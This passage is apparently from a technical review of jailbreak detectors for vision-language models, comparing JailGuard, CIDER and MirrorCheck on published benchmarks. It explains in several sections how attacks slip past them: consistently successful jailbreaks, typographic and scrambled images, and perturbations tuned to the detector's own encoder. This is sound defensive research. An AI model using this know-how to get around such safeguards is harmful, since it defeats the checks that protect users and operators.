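The threshold for this score was 0.1, which works fairly well on the invented similarities above. The single refusal scores 0.141 with four variants and 0.132 with eight, so its score is above the threshold both times and barely depends on the number of variants. The open question scores 0.045 and 0.023, below the threshold, so it passes both times.

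Mean squared error did slightly worse than the divergence on real data, averaging 78.20% accuracy against 80.40% on 1,000 text inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks and harmless inputs had fairly similar mean squared errors, so accuracy depended heavily on the exact threshold, and a threshold tuned on the training portion produced more false alarms on the test portion. They still consider mean squared error a workable substitute when computing resources are limited. The 2.2-point gap isn't large compared with the effect of the sample, since the default set-up averaged 81.70% on the inputs used for comparing vector models and 80.40% on these.

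A detector can also compare the model's internal states instead of its answers. *NeuroArmor* (2026) builds safe variants of a prompt and compares the model's internal state on the prompt with its states on those variants. Depending on the result, it can send the prompt to a branch that refuses or to one that tries to give a helpful answer. Differences in how answers are worded can't affect this comparison, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers using a commercial model don't have. Because it compares the prompt with safe versions, it might also detect a jailbreak that works on every altered copy.

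## How many attacks JailGuard catches, by type of attack

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 10,000 text prompts and 1,000 pairs of an image and a text prompt, all of which they collected themselves. Attacks make up 40% of each group. JailGuard protected a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in the text tests and MiniGPT-4 in the image tests. Both models are now old, and later tests on other models gave much weaker results.

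### What the test set contains

The image group has 400 attacks. Zhang and colleagues made 200 of them with the method of Qi and colleagues, tuning the pixels against MiniGPT-4. The other 200 are typographic attacks from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful questions that put the sensitive words in a picture instead of the text. Half of these pictures show the words on a blank background, and half on an image generated by Stable Diffusion. MiniGPT-4 had probably seen some of the 600 harmless inputs during training, which may have made its answers more consistent than they would be on unfamiliar photos.

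Half of the 4,000 text attacks are jailbreaks from seven methods, and the other half are prompt injections from five methods. The 6,000 harmless prompts are questions from public instruction-tuning datasets.

The evaluation included only attacks that had worked on the unprotected model. For the text jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how fully it violated OpenAI's usage policies and kept only the prompts whose answers received a 5. Two co-authors then read every remaining prompt with its answer. Their verdicts had a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. A third co-author helped settle their disagreements.

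This vetting makes the labels unusually trustworthy, but it also affected how many prompts of each attack type remained. DeepInception wraps a request in nested fictional scenes, and only two of its 300 prompts passed. JailGuard's detection rate for that method can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Results for all attacks together

The table compares JailGuard's default mixture of mutators with some of the 12 other defences that Zhang and colleagues tested. Only two of the 12 could handle images.

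| Inputs | Defence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | JailGuard | 82.90% | 74.00% | 88.25% |
| Images | ECSO: the model judges whether the input is harmful | 70.70% | 82.42% | 34.00% |
| Images | Self-reminder: added instructions to refuse harmful requests | 61.50% | 60.87% | 10.50% |
| Text | JailGuard | 86.14% | 80.58% | 86.10% |
| Text | SmoothLLM with character swaps | 74.33% | 83.09% | 44.98% |
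| Text | Self-reminder | 73.17% | 82.08% | 42.13% |
| Text | GPT-3.5 judges whether the prompt is an attack | 72.55% | 60.88% | 87.78% |
| Text | Three toxicity classifiers combined | 60.41% | 50.52% | 49.48% |
| Text | Perplexity: flags text that a language model finds unlikely | 43.23% | 41.29% | 99.43% |

JailGuard caught 353 of the 400 image attacks and 3,444 of the 4,000 text attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would be 60% accurate on either the image or the text inputs. Self-reminder on images and the toxicity classifiers on text were only slightly more accurate than that.

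JailGuard has the highest accuracy in both groups by a wide margin, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Self-reminder and SmoothLLM are not detectors, so Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as caught when the answer contained a refusal phrase, and answers to failed prompt injections rarely contain one. JailGuard's threshold was also fitted to this dataset, while the perplexity filter used a cutoff taken from a different set of prompts. The filter flagged 94% of harmless prompts, and a better cutoff would surely have improved its accuracy.

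Asking GPT-3.5 directly caught slightly more text attacks than JailGuard did, but it also flagged 38% of harmless prompts, compared with JailGuard's 14%. One of the harmless prompts GPT-3.5 flagged was a request for a wine list formatted with "bullets".

### Which attacks get through

JailGuard missed 47 image attacks. Its recall was at least 76.5% on both optimised and typographic images, because each family has 200 attacks and JailGuard would have caught 153 of them even if all 47 misses were in the same family. ECSO's detection rate on the three kinds of image attack ranged from 18% to 48%.

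The typographic result is surprising, because readable text usually survives a mild alteration. Rotation probably explains part of it, since about a third of the image variants are rotated by a random angle and many end up sideways or upside down. The number of variants also matters, because one refusal among the eight can trigger the flag. If an attack works on each variant independently with probability $p$, JailGuard misses it with probability $p^8$.

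If every image attack had the same probability $p$ of surviving an alteration, JailGuard's published recall of 88.25% would mean $p \approx 0.77$. The same recall would result if about 12% of the attacks always survived and the rest never did, so recall is a poor measure of how brittle the attacks are.

On text, JailGuard's default mixture was right more than 70% of the time on ten of the twelve attack methods. Single mutators were less even:

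- Synonym Replacement detected 96.84% of attacks from TAP, which uses a language model to refine a request until it works. It was also the best mutator on plain injections, but did worse than most others on role-play templates.
- Translation detected 90.31% of the template attacks and 88.84% of those called Jailbroken, which exploit known gaps in safety training.
- Punctuation Insertion had the lowest rates of all on the template attacks and on GPTFuzz, which generates new versions of such templates.

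Long templates explain most of this pattern, because they are more likely to keep working after a few stray characters are added than after a full rewrite. Inserting characters and taking a majority vote, as SmoothLLM does, gave detection rates that varied even more by type of attack. This method detected 90.32% of GPTFuzz attacks, 62.80% of Jailbroken attacks, and 55.56% of attacks that change the model's sampling settings.

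### Tuning and testing on the same data

The headline figures include the randomly chosen 70% of the data used for tuning, so only 3,000 of the text inputs and 300 of the image inputs were new to the detector.

Overfitting probably matters little for text, because a handful of settings can't closely fit the quirks of 7,000 prompts. The risk is greater for images, because there are 120 ways to choose three mutators from ten and only 700 inputs to base the choice on. The chosen mixture beat the best single mutator by 1.8 percentage points. Sampling error alone could shift the image recall by about three points in either direction.

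A random split also puts the same attack methods on both sides, so even the untouched 30% contains only new examples of familiar attacks. A harder test would keep a whole method out of the tuning data. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* does this with one of its data sources, training its own detector on two kinds of attack and testing it on a third. Zhang and colleagues warn that JailGuard's performance may not hold on unseen attacks and that its settings are specific to the model.

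### Later tests on other models

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* ran JailGuard with its published defaults on three open models. The test set has about 1,900 inputs, nearly half of them malicious. Only 350 of the malicious inputs include an image: 200 use optimised images and 150 come from FigStep. The other malicious inputs are text, and some are plain harmful questions with no jailbreak.

| Protected model | Recall | Harmless inputs flagged | AUROC |
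|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 86.0% | 35.3% | 0.778 |
| InternVL3 | 60.0% | 21.6% | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.1% | 51.9% | 0.440 |

On LLaVA, JailGuard's recall matches the original results, but it flags a third of the harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, it does worse than guessing, partly because the model refused the optimised images too consistently for its responses to diverge, while some other prompts jailbroke it repeatedly. The paper's own detectors, which use the model's internal state from a single pass, reached average AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 on the same inputs, but they needed examples of attacks for training.

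The table gives JailGuard's AUROC on each attack, from *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack: the request as a flowchart | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| JOOD: inputs unlike those in safety training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| HADES: readable text, a harmful picture and tuned noise | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
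| MML: the request scrambled across text and image | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| VAJM: the optimised images of Qi and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| UMK: image and text tuned together | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

JailGuard did best on optimised images, as the premise predicts, but only when protecting CogVLM. On the other two models, it did no better than guessing on those images, though Zhang and colleagues had used the same method to make half of their image attacks. The model being protected seems to matter at least as much as the type of attack.

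JailGuard scored worst on MML attacks on all three models. On Qwen2.5-VL, a harmless input had a higher divergence than an MML attack about 77% of the time. This may be because MML gives the model a fixed procedure for unscrambling the request, so the model's answers follow much the same layout whenever it complies.

These figures deserve some caution, because *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work, reports much better ones. It gives JailGuard averages of 0.73 on LLaVA, 0.53 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.74 on CogVLM over five of the six attacks. The revised averages on the same five are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.61, which takes JailGuard from fair to useless on LLaVA. Other detectors' scores also changed between the versions, some up and some down, which is consistent with a change in the harmless inputs.

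The AUROCs in the earlier version help explain the very low F1 scores it reports for JailGuard. On LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.73, so the divergence score partly separated attacks from benign inputs, and the F1 of 0.170 was due in large part to a badly placed threshold. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, so a different threshold would have helped little.

All of these tests come from researchers proposing a rival detector, who have little reason to tune JailGuard carefully. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* states that its configuration of JailGuard may be suboptimal. An AUROC computed from divergence alone also leaves out JailGuard's refusal rule. This omission could explain some of the poor results on optimised images, but not the cases in which the model complied.

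### When the model complies with every variant

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* found that FigStep's typographic images often jailbroke LLaVA consistently. LLaVA could presumably still read the request after the image had been altered, so it answered every time, and always on the same topic. The answers therefore diverged little, as eight answers to a harmless question about an image would, and JailGuard let the attack through.

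The chance of a miss, $p^8$, rises quickly as attacks get more reliable. If JailGuard passes an input, the protected model answers the original, so a harmful answer reaches the user only if the attack succeeds on all eight altered copies and on the original. The figures are based on the assumption that the original input works as often as an altered one.

| Chance that the attack works on each try | JailGuard misses it | User gets a harmful answer |
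|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 17% | 13% |
| 90% | 43% | 39% |
| 95% | 66% | 63% |
| 99% | 92% | 91% |

JailGuard is much better at catching attacks that work about half the time than attacks that work almost always, against which it is nearly useless. Its average recall therefore depends on how many of the test attacks almost always work. Attacks in the original dataset had to have succeeded against the model but did not have to do so consistently, so the dataset could include many that often fail and are easy to catch however the mutators alter them.

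When the model complies with an attack every time, its answers can be as similar to each other as its answers to an ordinary factual question, and more similar than its answers to an open-ended one. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would therefore also flag many harmless questions.

The content of the answers reveals the attack, but the divergence score does not measure content. A classifier applied to just one of the eight answers might flag it as harmful. Pairing JailGuard with such a classifier could help, but it would add the classifier's false alarms to JailGuard's own. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to simply combining existing detectors. They did not test JailGuard in such a combination, so it is unknown how much recall it would gain or how many false alarms it would add.

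### Requests near the edge of what the model refuses

In other cases the model complies every time because it would have answered anyway. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* gives the example of a request to predict personality from facial features, taken from FigTxt, a set of text-only prompts. Two of the three versions shown no longer mention personality, so the alterations had removed the objectionable part, but the answers stayed close enough in subject to keep the divergence low.

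This miss has a different cause from FigStep's. FigStep gets around a refusal, so altering the input could break the attack and make the model refuse again. If the model doesn't refuse the underlying request in the first place, the attack is unnecessary and altering it doesn't lead to a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in the attacks that none of the mutators in JailGuard's mixture could catch, which were mainly less severe requests, close to the boundary of what the model will answer. Their example is a TAP prompt in which a supposed novelist asks how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. SmoothLLM and Self-reminder also missed it. Real novelists ask such questions about smuggling, so a detector sensitive enough to flag this prompt would probably flag theirs.

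Borderline attacks make up a limited share of the test set. Zhang and colleagues estimated the accuracy JailGuard would reach with an ideal choice of mutators. At that accuracy, it would misclassify about 411 of the 10,000 text inputs and 18 of the 1,000 image inputs, including harmless open-ended questions as well as borderline attacks. The share of borderline attacks could easily be higher on a real service, because the vetting of text jailbreaks kept only those whose answers clearly broke OpenAI's policies.

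## Denoising the image and comparing it before and after

JailGuard classifies an input using the protected model's answers, while other detectors compare the image with a denoised copy. If the image was closer in meaning to a harmful request before denoising than after, it probably contained an optimised perturbation. CIDER, a detector from 2024, makes this comparison without querying the protected model.

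### What a denoiser keeps and what it removes

In a natural photo, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, edges are continuous and textures repeat. A denoiser uses these regularities to estimate which pixel differences belong to the picture and which are noise. An optimised perturbation looks much like noise by this standard, because the attacker chose each change for its effect on the model, whether or not it fits the surrounding pixels. Denoising therefore tends to weaken the perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable.

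Simple denoisers apply a fixed rule. The non-local means filter, which feature squeezing also used, averages similar patches from different parts of the image. A diffusion denoiser instead uses a neural network that has learned to predict the noise in images that its developers deliberately made noisy. To clean an image $x_0$, the defender first mixes it with random noise to get $x_t$, as DiffPure does. The network then predicts the noise, $\hat\eta$, and removing it gives an estimate of the original:

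$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\eta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

At high noise levels a single estimate comes out blurry, so diffusion models usually remove the noise in many small steps.

The denoising network has learned to remove random noise, but an adversarial perturbation isn't random. Adding random noise first makes the perturbation a small part of a larger disturbance that the network can handle. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that this approach generalises well to unseen attacks and requires no changes to the vision-language model.

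The noise level determines how thoroughly the noise hides the perturbation. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common in diffusion models, and the attacker changes each one by 16/255 of that range, or about 0.125.

| Noise level $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ | Perturbation left in the mixture | Noise relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2 times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 5 times as large |
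| 0.75 | 0.08 | 9 times as large |

The noise also hides faint parts of the picture. A pale grey line that differs from its background by 0.125 disappears as completely as the perturbation does, and the network can restore it only by estimating what was there from the surroundings and its training images. Too little noise leaves much of the perturbation in place, while too much causes the network to fill in plausible details that were never there. Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure with anywhere from 50 to 750 noise steps.

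### What CIDER compares

In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that an optimised jailbreak image carries some of the meaning of a harmful request. They used the image and text encoders of LLaVA-1.5, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors that can be compared by cosine similarity. They paired 40 harmful requests with five images made by the method of Qi and colleagues and with five ordinary photos.

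For almost every request, the adversarial images were more similar to the request than the ordinary photos were, but similarity varied so much between requests that no single cutoff separated the two groups. Denoising helped because it steadily lowered the similarity of the adversarial images and changed that of the ordinary photos less.

The figures below are invented to show why the drop is more useful than the similarity itself.

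| Request and image | Similarity before | Similarity after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A, ordinary photo | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.002 |
| Request A, adversarial image | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| Request B, ordinary photo | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.003 |
| Request B, adversarial image | 0.230 | 0.205 | 0.025 |

A cutoff of 0.19 on the similarity before denoising would miss the attack with request A and flag the ordinary photo with request B. A cutoff of 0.01 on the drop in similarity after denoising would classify all four cases correctly.

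CIDER runs its diffusion denoiser for 350 iterations and saves a copy every 50, which gives seven denoised copies $x_d$. With $T$ as the vector for the user's text and $I(\cdot)$ as the vector for an image, it flags the input if any copy satisfies

$$\cos\big(T, I(x)\big) - \cos\big(T, I(x_d)\big) > \tau.$$

If CIDER flags an input, the user gets a fixed refusal. Otherwise the protected model receives the original image, so the denoiser never degrades the image the model answers about.

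The check uses only the encoders and the denoiser, not the protected model, so an operator can put CIDER in front of a commercial model without access to the model's weights. Xu and colleagues found that one threshold worked for several models, and suggest that attacks on different models leave similar noise patterns.

They set the threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, but they paired those images with harmful requests. The nominal 5% false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would flag harmless questions.

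### Detection rates and the effect on ordinary tasks

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on 160 harmful requests paired with images from the attack of Qi and colleagues, and it detected 79.69% of the pairs. JailGuard's detection rate on the same kind of attack varied widely with the model it protected, from 32.25% for InstructBLIP and 39.50% for LLaVA to 94.00% for GPT-4V. The comparison includes pairs that would have failed to jailbreak the model. JailGuard's developers excluded such pairs from their own tests.

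CIDER also reduced how often harmful answers reached the user. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. LLaVA must therefore have refused or harmlessly answered every pair that CIDER missed.

The detection rate was similar (81.37%) on requests from another dataset and higher (93.87%) on ImgJP, a different method for optimising images. These tests contain hundreds of pairs but few distinct images. The main set pairs each request with five images, so its 800 pairs are much better evidence of how CIDER handles different requests than of how it handles different perturbations.

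CIDER also hurt ordinary use. On MM-Vet, which tests answering questions about pictures, protected models scored about 30% lower. CIDER doesn't alter the images it passes, so essentially the whole loss must come from false alarms. If the blocked questions were about as hard as the rest, CIDER blocked roughly 30% of the questions, six times the intended rate.

The way Xu and colleagues set the threshold probably explains much of this gap. A harmful request has little to do with a random photo, so denoising has little similarity to remove. A harmless question is usually about the picture, so the text and image match well. If someone asks about the breed of a dog in a photo, smoothing the dog's fur may weaken that match enough for CIDER to flag the input. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the gap to CIDER's strict policy of refusing every flagged input, and suggest using several thresholds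 for different kinds of content.

Replacing the diffusion denoiser with non-local means raised the average attack success rate across four models from 3.16% to 5.13%, and almost all of the increase came from LLaVA. The average MM-Vet score fell from 18.5 to 17.2. A simple filter therefore provides much of the protection, but the diffusion model better preserves the details needed to answer ordinary questions.

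CIDER added about a second per input on the hardware that Xu and colleagues used. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer, because CIDER finishes before the model starts generating it.

### Tests by other researchers

Liang and colleagues measured CIDER's AUROC on the same six attacks they used for JailGuard.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack: flowcharts | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
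| JOOD: inputs unlike those in safety training | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HADES: readable text, a harmful picture and tuned noise | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| MML: the request scrambled across text and image | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| VAJM: the optimised images of Qi and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| UMK: image and text tuned together | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

CIDER scored below chance on VAJM and UMK in five of six cases, so harmless inputs usually lost more similarity than attacks did. It should do best on these two attacks, because both rely on optimised pixels, but it did much better on flowcharts, which contain no optimised perturbation.

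The choice of harmless inputs probably explains the poor scores on optimised images. Xu and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary images paired with the same harmful requests, while Liang and colleagues used harmless questions that relate to their images, as most real questions do. The scores also depend on which harmless questions are used. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, the earlier version of the work, CIDER's average on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.62 to 0.49 when the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet2 instead of SEED-Bench, both tests of visual understanding.

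The earlier version also reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. CIDER caught none of the VAJM or UMK attacks on LLaVA and CogVLM, and on Qwen2.5-VL it caught 4.3% of the VAJM attacks and 0.5% of the UMK attacks.

These tests and the JailGuard tests come from the same researchers, who were proposing a rival detector. Even so, a better threshold would not help where the AUROC is below 0.5. Reversing the rule would improve those scores, but there would be no reason to expect the reversed rule to work on other inputs.

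### A shift in the embedding or a change in the answer

A detector could also give the protected model both the original and the denoised image and compare its answers. This would measure whether the suspicious part of the image changes the model's behaviour, which is what the operator cares about, but the model would have to generate at least two answers.

Comparing answers has a more serious weakness when denoising only partly works. Xu and colleagues found that their denoised adversarial images still jailbroke the model on a significant number of requests, even though the images' similarity to those requests had dropped. In these cases the answers before and after denoising would both be harmful and would agree, but CIDER can still detect the drop in similarity. Denoising worked better for Qi and colleagues, whose images lost nearly all their effect at a suitable noise level. Xu and colleagues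 also tried giving the model the denoised version of each flagged image instead of refusing. This almost eliminated the performance loss on MM-Vet but greatly weakened the protection against jailbreaks.

The embedding shift can also mislead because it measures how closely a picture matches a sentence, which can change without affecting whether the model complies. The shift depends on the encoder too. The flowchart attack doesn't need tuning to a particular model, yet CIDER's AUROC on it ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, which suggests Liang and colleagues changed the encoder along with the protected model. An attack tuned to one encoder may produce hardly any shift in another.

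| | Shift in the embedding | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector runs | Denoiser and encoders | Denoiser and at least two full answers |
| Attack still works after denoising | Can detect it | Usually misses it |
| Denoising blurs a detail the user asked about | May flag the input | Likely to flag the input |
| Attack that the model would refuse anyway | Can flag it | Misses it unless it has a refusal rule |

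Recent detectors combine or extend these signals, mostly using ordinary image transformations instead of a denoiser. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) first checks how consistent an image stays under changes that preserve its content, which takes very little computation and clears most clean images. It then checks the remaining images for discrepancies in a text-embedding space, and uses a powerful language model only when needed to resolve conflicting responses. The method targets images that lead models to plausible but wrong answers, so its reported accuracy may not carry over to jailbreaks.

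Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how well an image matches each of a fixed set of general prompts. A small classifier then uses a summary of those matches, and of how stable they are under weak image transformations, to decide whether the image is adversarial. Unlike CIDER, the method doesn't depend on the user's question. But they used CLIP-style models, which score how well images match text and don't write answers, so the results concern images that change a model's predictions, not images that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

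### Attacks without a perturbation

Denoising can expose an attack only if it removes something the attack needs. Large, readable text should survive mild denoising, as it survives a mild blur. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for optimised images, and for typographic attacks they suggest optical character recognition, which extracts the text from an image.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested a version of CIDER on harmful requests in six visual formats, including FigStep, flowcharts, low-contrast text and a grid that scatters the request among distracting content. The AUROC was 0.515, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the detector caught only 1.0% of the attacks. The grids changed so little under denoising that the detector almost never flagged them. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence about CIDER itself, because the researchers used a simpler denoiser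 than CIDER's default and did not repeat the test after correcting errors they later found in their implementation.

Reading the text was far more effective in their other experiments. When the vision-language model transcribed the images and passed the text to a separate safety classifier, the classifier blocked 67% to 90% of attacks, up from zero. False alarms also rose, by 9 to 70 percentage points depending on the classifier.

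Denoising also does little to reveal an ordinary image of a harmful scene. If a user uploads a photo of a weapon and asks how to build it, the denoised photo still shows the weapon, so its similarity to the question barely drops. With scrambled requests, the accompanying text is mostly about unscrambling, so it has little similarity to the image for denoising to reduce. This may explain CIDER's low scores on MML.

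CIDER's good results on flowcharts seem to contradict this, but the drop may occur because denoising damages the boxes, arrows and letters. Denoising would probably damage a harmless flowchart, such as one for assembling a bookshelf, in the same way. If so, CIDER was detecting flowcharts rather than attacks, and the high scores would disappear in a test where the harmless images were flowcharts too.

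### Documents and small print

Fine text is hard for a denoiser because thin strokes and noise are both small, sharp changes in brightness. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a page with 50 lines of text is shrunk to fewer than seven pixels per line, including the gap between lines. A diffusion model trained mainly on photographs may replace the letters with letter-like shapes that spell something else.

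Denoising can change small details in an image, which is a particular problem for a detector that compares answers. If denoising turns an 8 into a 3 on a photographed invoice, the detector may flag a harmless question about the total, just as rotating a photographed letter can cause a false alarm. Adding less noise would preserve the digits but also more of any adversarial perturbation.

The embedding shift may be less sensitive to small changes, because one changed digit hardly affects a vector that summarises the whole page. Xu and colleagues found that CIDER had little effect on MM-Vet scores for reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics, while scores for recognition, general knowledge and writing fell most. These results are encouraging for receipts and forms, but MM-Vet doesn't test dense documents. However, the flowchart scores suggest that denoising can change a diagram's embedding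 a great deal.

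## Drawing the image again from the model's own description

A detector can also check whether the protected model describes an image correctly. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu et al., 2024) has the model describe the image, has a text-to-image model draw that description, and compares the drawing with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a leopard as a man on a horse, the drawing will look nothing like the input. The method works well against many attacks of that kind, but it suits jailbreaks much less because a model can describe a jailbreak image correctly and still give the harmful answer.

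### From picture to words and back

Let $F$ be the protected model, $x$ the image and $p$ the prompt, which can be empty if the model only writes captions. The model produces a text $t$, and a text-to-image model $G$ draws it:

$$t = F(x, p), \qquad x_{\text{gen}} = G(t).$$

Fares and colleagues mostly use Stable Diffusion as $G$. It is a diffusion model, like CIDER's denoiser, but it starts from pure noise and steers towards the text as it removes the noise. An image encoder $I$ then turns both pictures into vectors, and the detector computes their cosine similarity:

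$$S(x) = \cos\big(I(x),\; I(x_{\text{gen}})\big).$$

MirrorCheck flags the image if $S(x) < \tau$. MagNet's autoencoder also compressed an image and rebuilt it, and Fares and colleagues describe MirrorCheck as an autoencoder whose compressed form is a sentence. Anything the sentence leaves out, including an attacker's pixel changes, can't carry over to the new image.

Fares and colleagues chose not to score how well the original image matches the caption, though that would be simpler, because models that match pictures with text tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words. These models are poor at judging where things are or who is doing what, so a caption with the right nouns in the wrong arrangement could still score well. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 may make the same mistakes when it redraws the image, because it encodes its prompts with the text half of CLIP, which is a matching model of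 this kind.

The experiments support the choice more clearly. When Fares and colleagues used CLIP to compare images directly with the model's responses, accuracy was between 51% and 62% on test sets that were half attacks. This may be partly because some of the attacks tune the image so that a CLIP-like encoder matches it to the false caption.

Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel wouldn't work either, because two pictures of a leopard on a rock can differ in every pixel and still show the same thing.

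### A leopard and a man on a horse

In the October 2024 version of the paper, Fares and colleagues give an example with one photo, using the captioning model BLIP as the target and five CLIP image encoders for the comparison.

| | Clean photo | Attacked photo |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP's description | A leopard lying on a rock by a field | A man on a horse jumping a fence |
| Similarity, lowest and highest of five encoders | 0.835 and 0.927 | 0.431 and 0.655 |
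| Average similarity | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Any threshold between 0.57 and 0.87 separates the two, but the leopard is an easy case. Across the main test set, the average for BLIP was 0.735 on clean images and 0.499 on attacked ones. A threshold of 0.8 would work for the leopard but would flag a typical clean photo as attacked.

The scores of clean and attacked images also overlap. With one encoder, clean images scored from 0.162 to 0.911 and attacked images from 0.077 to 0.823. A clean image can score low if the description leaves out most of the scene or the generator draws it badly. Fares and colleagues name the generator's quality as the method's main limitation.

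### When the detector and the attacker use the same encoder

The encoder matters because some of these attacks work by manipulating an encoder's output. AttackVLM, the attack used in most of the tests, generates a picture from a caption that the attacker wants the model to produce. It then changes the input image's pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 until a stand-in encoder gives the image nearly the same vector as that picture. This is the transfer version. The query version refines the result by repeatedly querying the target model.

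If the detector happens to use the same encoder, the attack works on the detector too. The model describes a man on a horse, the generator draws one, and the encoder scores the attacked photo and the drawing as similar. This happened with the target model UniDiffuser and an encoder called ViT-B/32. Attacked images had an average similarity of 0.807 to their redrawn versions, against 0.750 for clean images, and the detector caught 36.8% of the attacks while flagging 63.6% of the clean images. Averaging over all five encoders brought recall back to 87%, with 13% of clean images flagged.

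### The randomised version

The revised paper adds Stochastic MirrorCheck, which is meant to stop an attacker from tuning an image against known parts. For each input, it picks one generator at random from a pool containing Stable Diffusion, UniDiffuser and ControlNet. It also picks $n$ image encoders from a larger collection, where $n$ is between 1 and 10, and adds a little random noise $\gamma$ to each encoder's weights $\phi_k$. The noise is fresh for every check, so Fares and colleagues call this a one-time-use perturbation. The score is the average over the chosen encoders:

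$$\bar S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(I_{\phi_k+\gamma}(x),\; I_{\phi_k+\gamma}(x_{\text{gen}})\big).$$

Each altered encoder processes both pictures, so the noise affects both sides of the comparison. The noise has to be small enough that the encoder still works. Fares and colleagues tested scales of 0.000005, 0.0005 and 0.001 and recommend the smaller two, but in their results accuracy does not steadily rise or fall with the noise scale. With ten encoders, the largest scale gave the best accuracy for five of the twelve combinations of model and attack. Adding encoders improved accuracy more consistently, up to about five to seven.

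The randomness is meant to defend against attackers who know about the detector. Fares and colleagues report high detection rates against one such attacker in a test on ten images. Against static attacks, the randomness helps mainly through averaging.

### Accuracy by model and attack

Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The MirrorCheck columns below use one setting of the randomised version, with ten encoders and the smallest noise. The last two columns show how JailGuard and CIDER did on the same attacks. Fares and colleagues adapted JailGuard to images for this comparison.

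| Protected model | Attack | Similarity, clean | Similarity, attacked | MirrorCheck accuracy | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.665 | 0.424 | 92.0% | 81% | 84% |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, query | 0.665 | 0.366 | 97.5% | 83% | 80% |
| BLIP | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.647 | 0.375 | 93.0% | 79% | 81% |
| BLIP | AttackVLM, query | 0.647 | 0.379 | 96.5% | 84% | 85% |
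| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.668 | 0.399 | 93.0% | 82% | 84% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, query | 0.668 | 0.372 | 97.8% | 80% | 77% |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 0.668 | 0.399 | 92.7% | 89% | 87% |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.605 | 0.372 | 89.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, query | 0.605 | 0.390 | 88.7% | 81% | 79% |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 0.712 | 0.595 | 84.5% | 85% | 83% |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 0.708 | 0.582 | 79.7% | 87% | 84% |
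| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.578 | 0.489 | 65.5% | 85% | 85% |

MirrorCheck is clearly ahead on the captioning models in the upper rows. On LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the gap between clean and attacked images is about half as wide as on those models. Attack-MMFM only makes the correct caption less likely, without pushing the model towards a particular false one, so the descriptions probably stay closer to the real picture. On MiniGPT-4, MirrorCheck trails both rivals by almost 20 points. The attack may often have failed to change what MiniGPT-4 wrote, in which case the image drawn from its description would show little sign of the attack.

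Fares and colleagues report slightly higher figures in their own comparison with other detectors. Ten of those twelve figures match the best result from the fifteen settings they tried for the same model and attack, and an operator couldn't know the best setting in advance.

MirrorCheck also works on image classifiers, with the class name as the description. Accuracy was 72% to 86% over five attacks on two classifiers.

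### How the threshold was chosen

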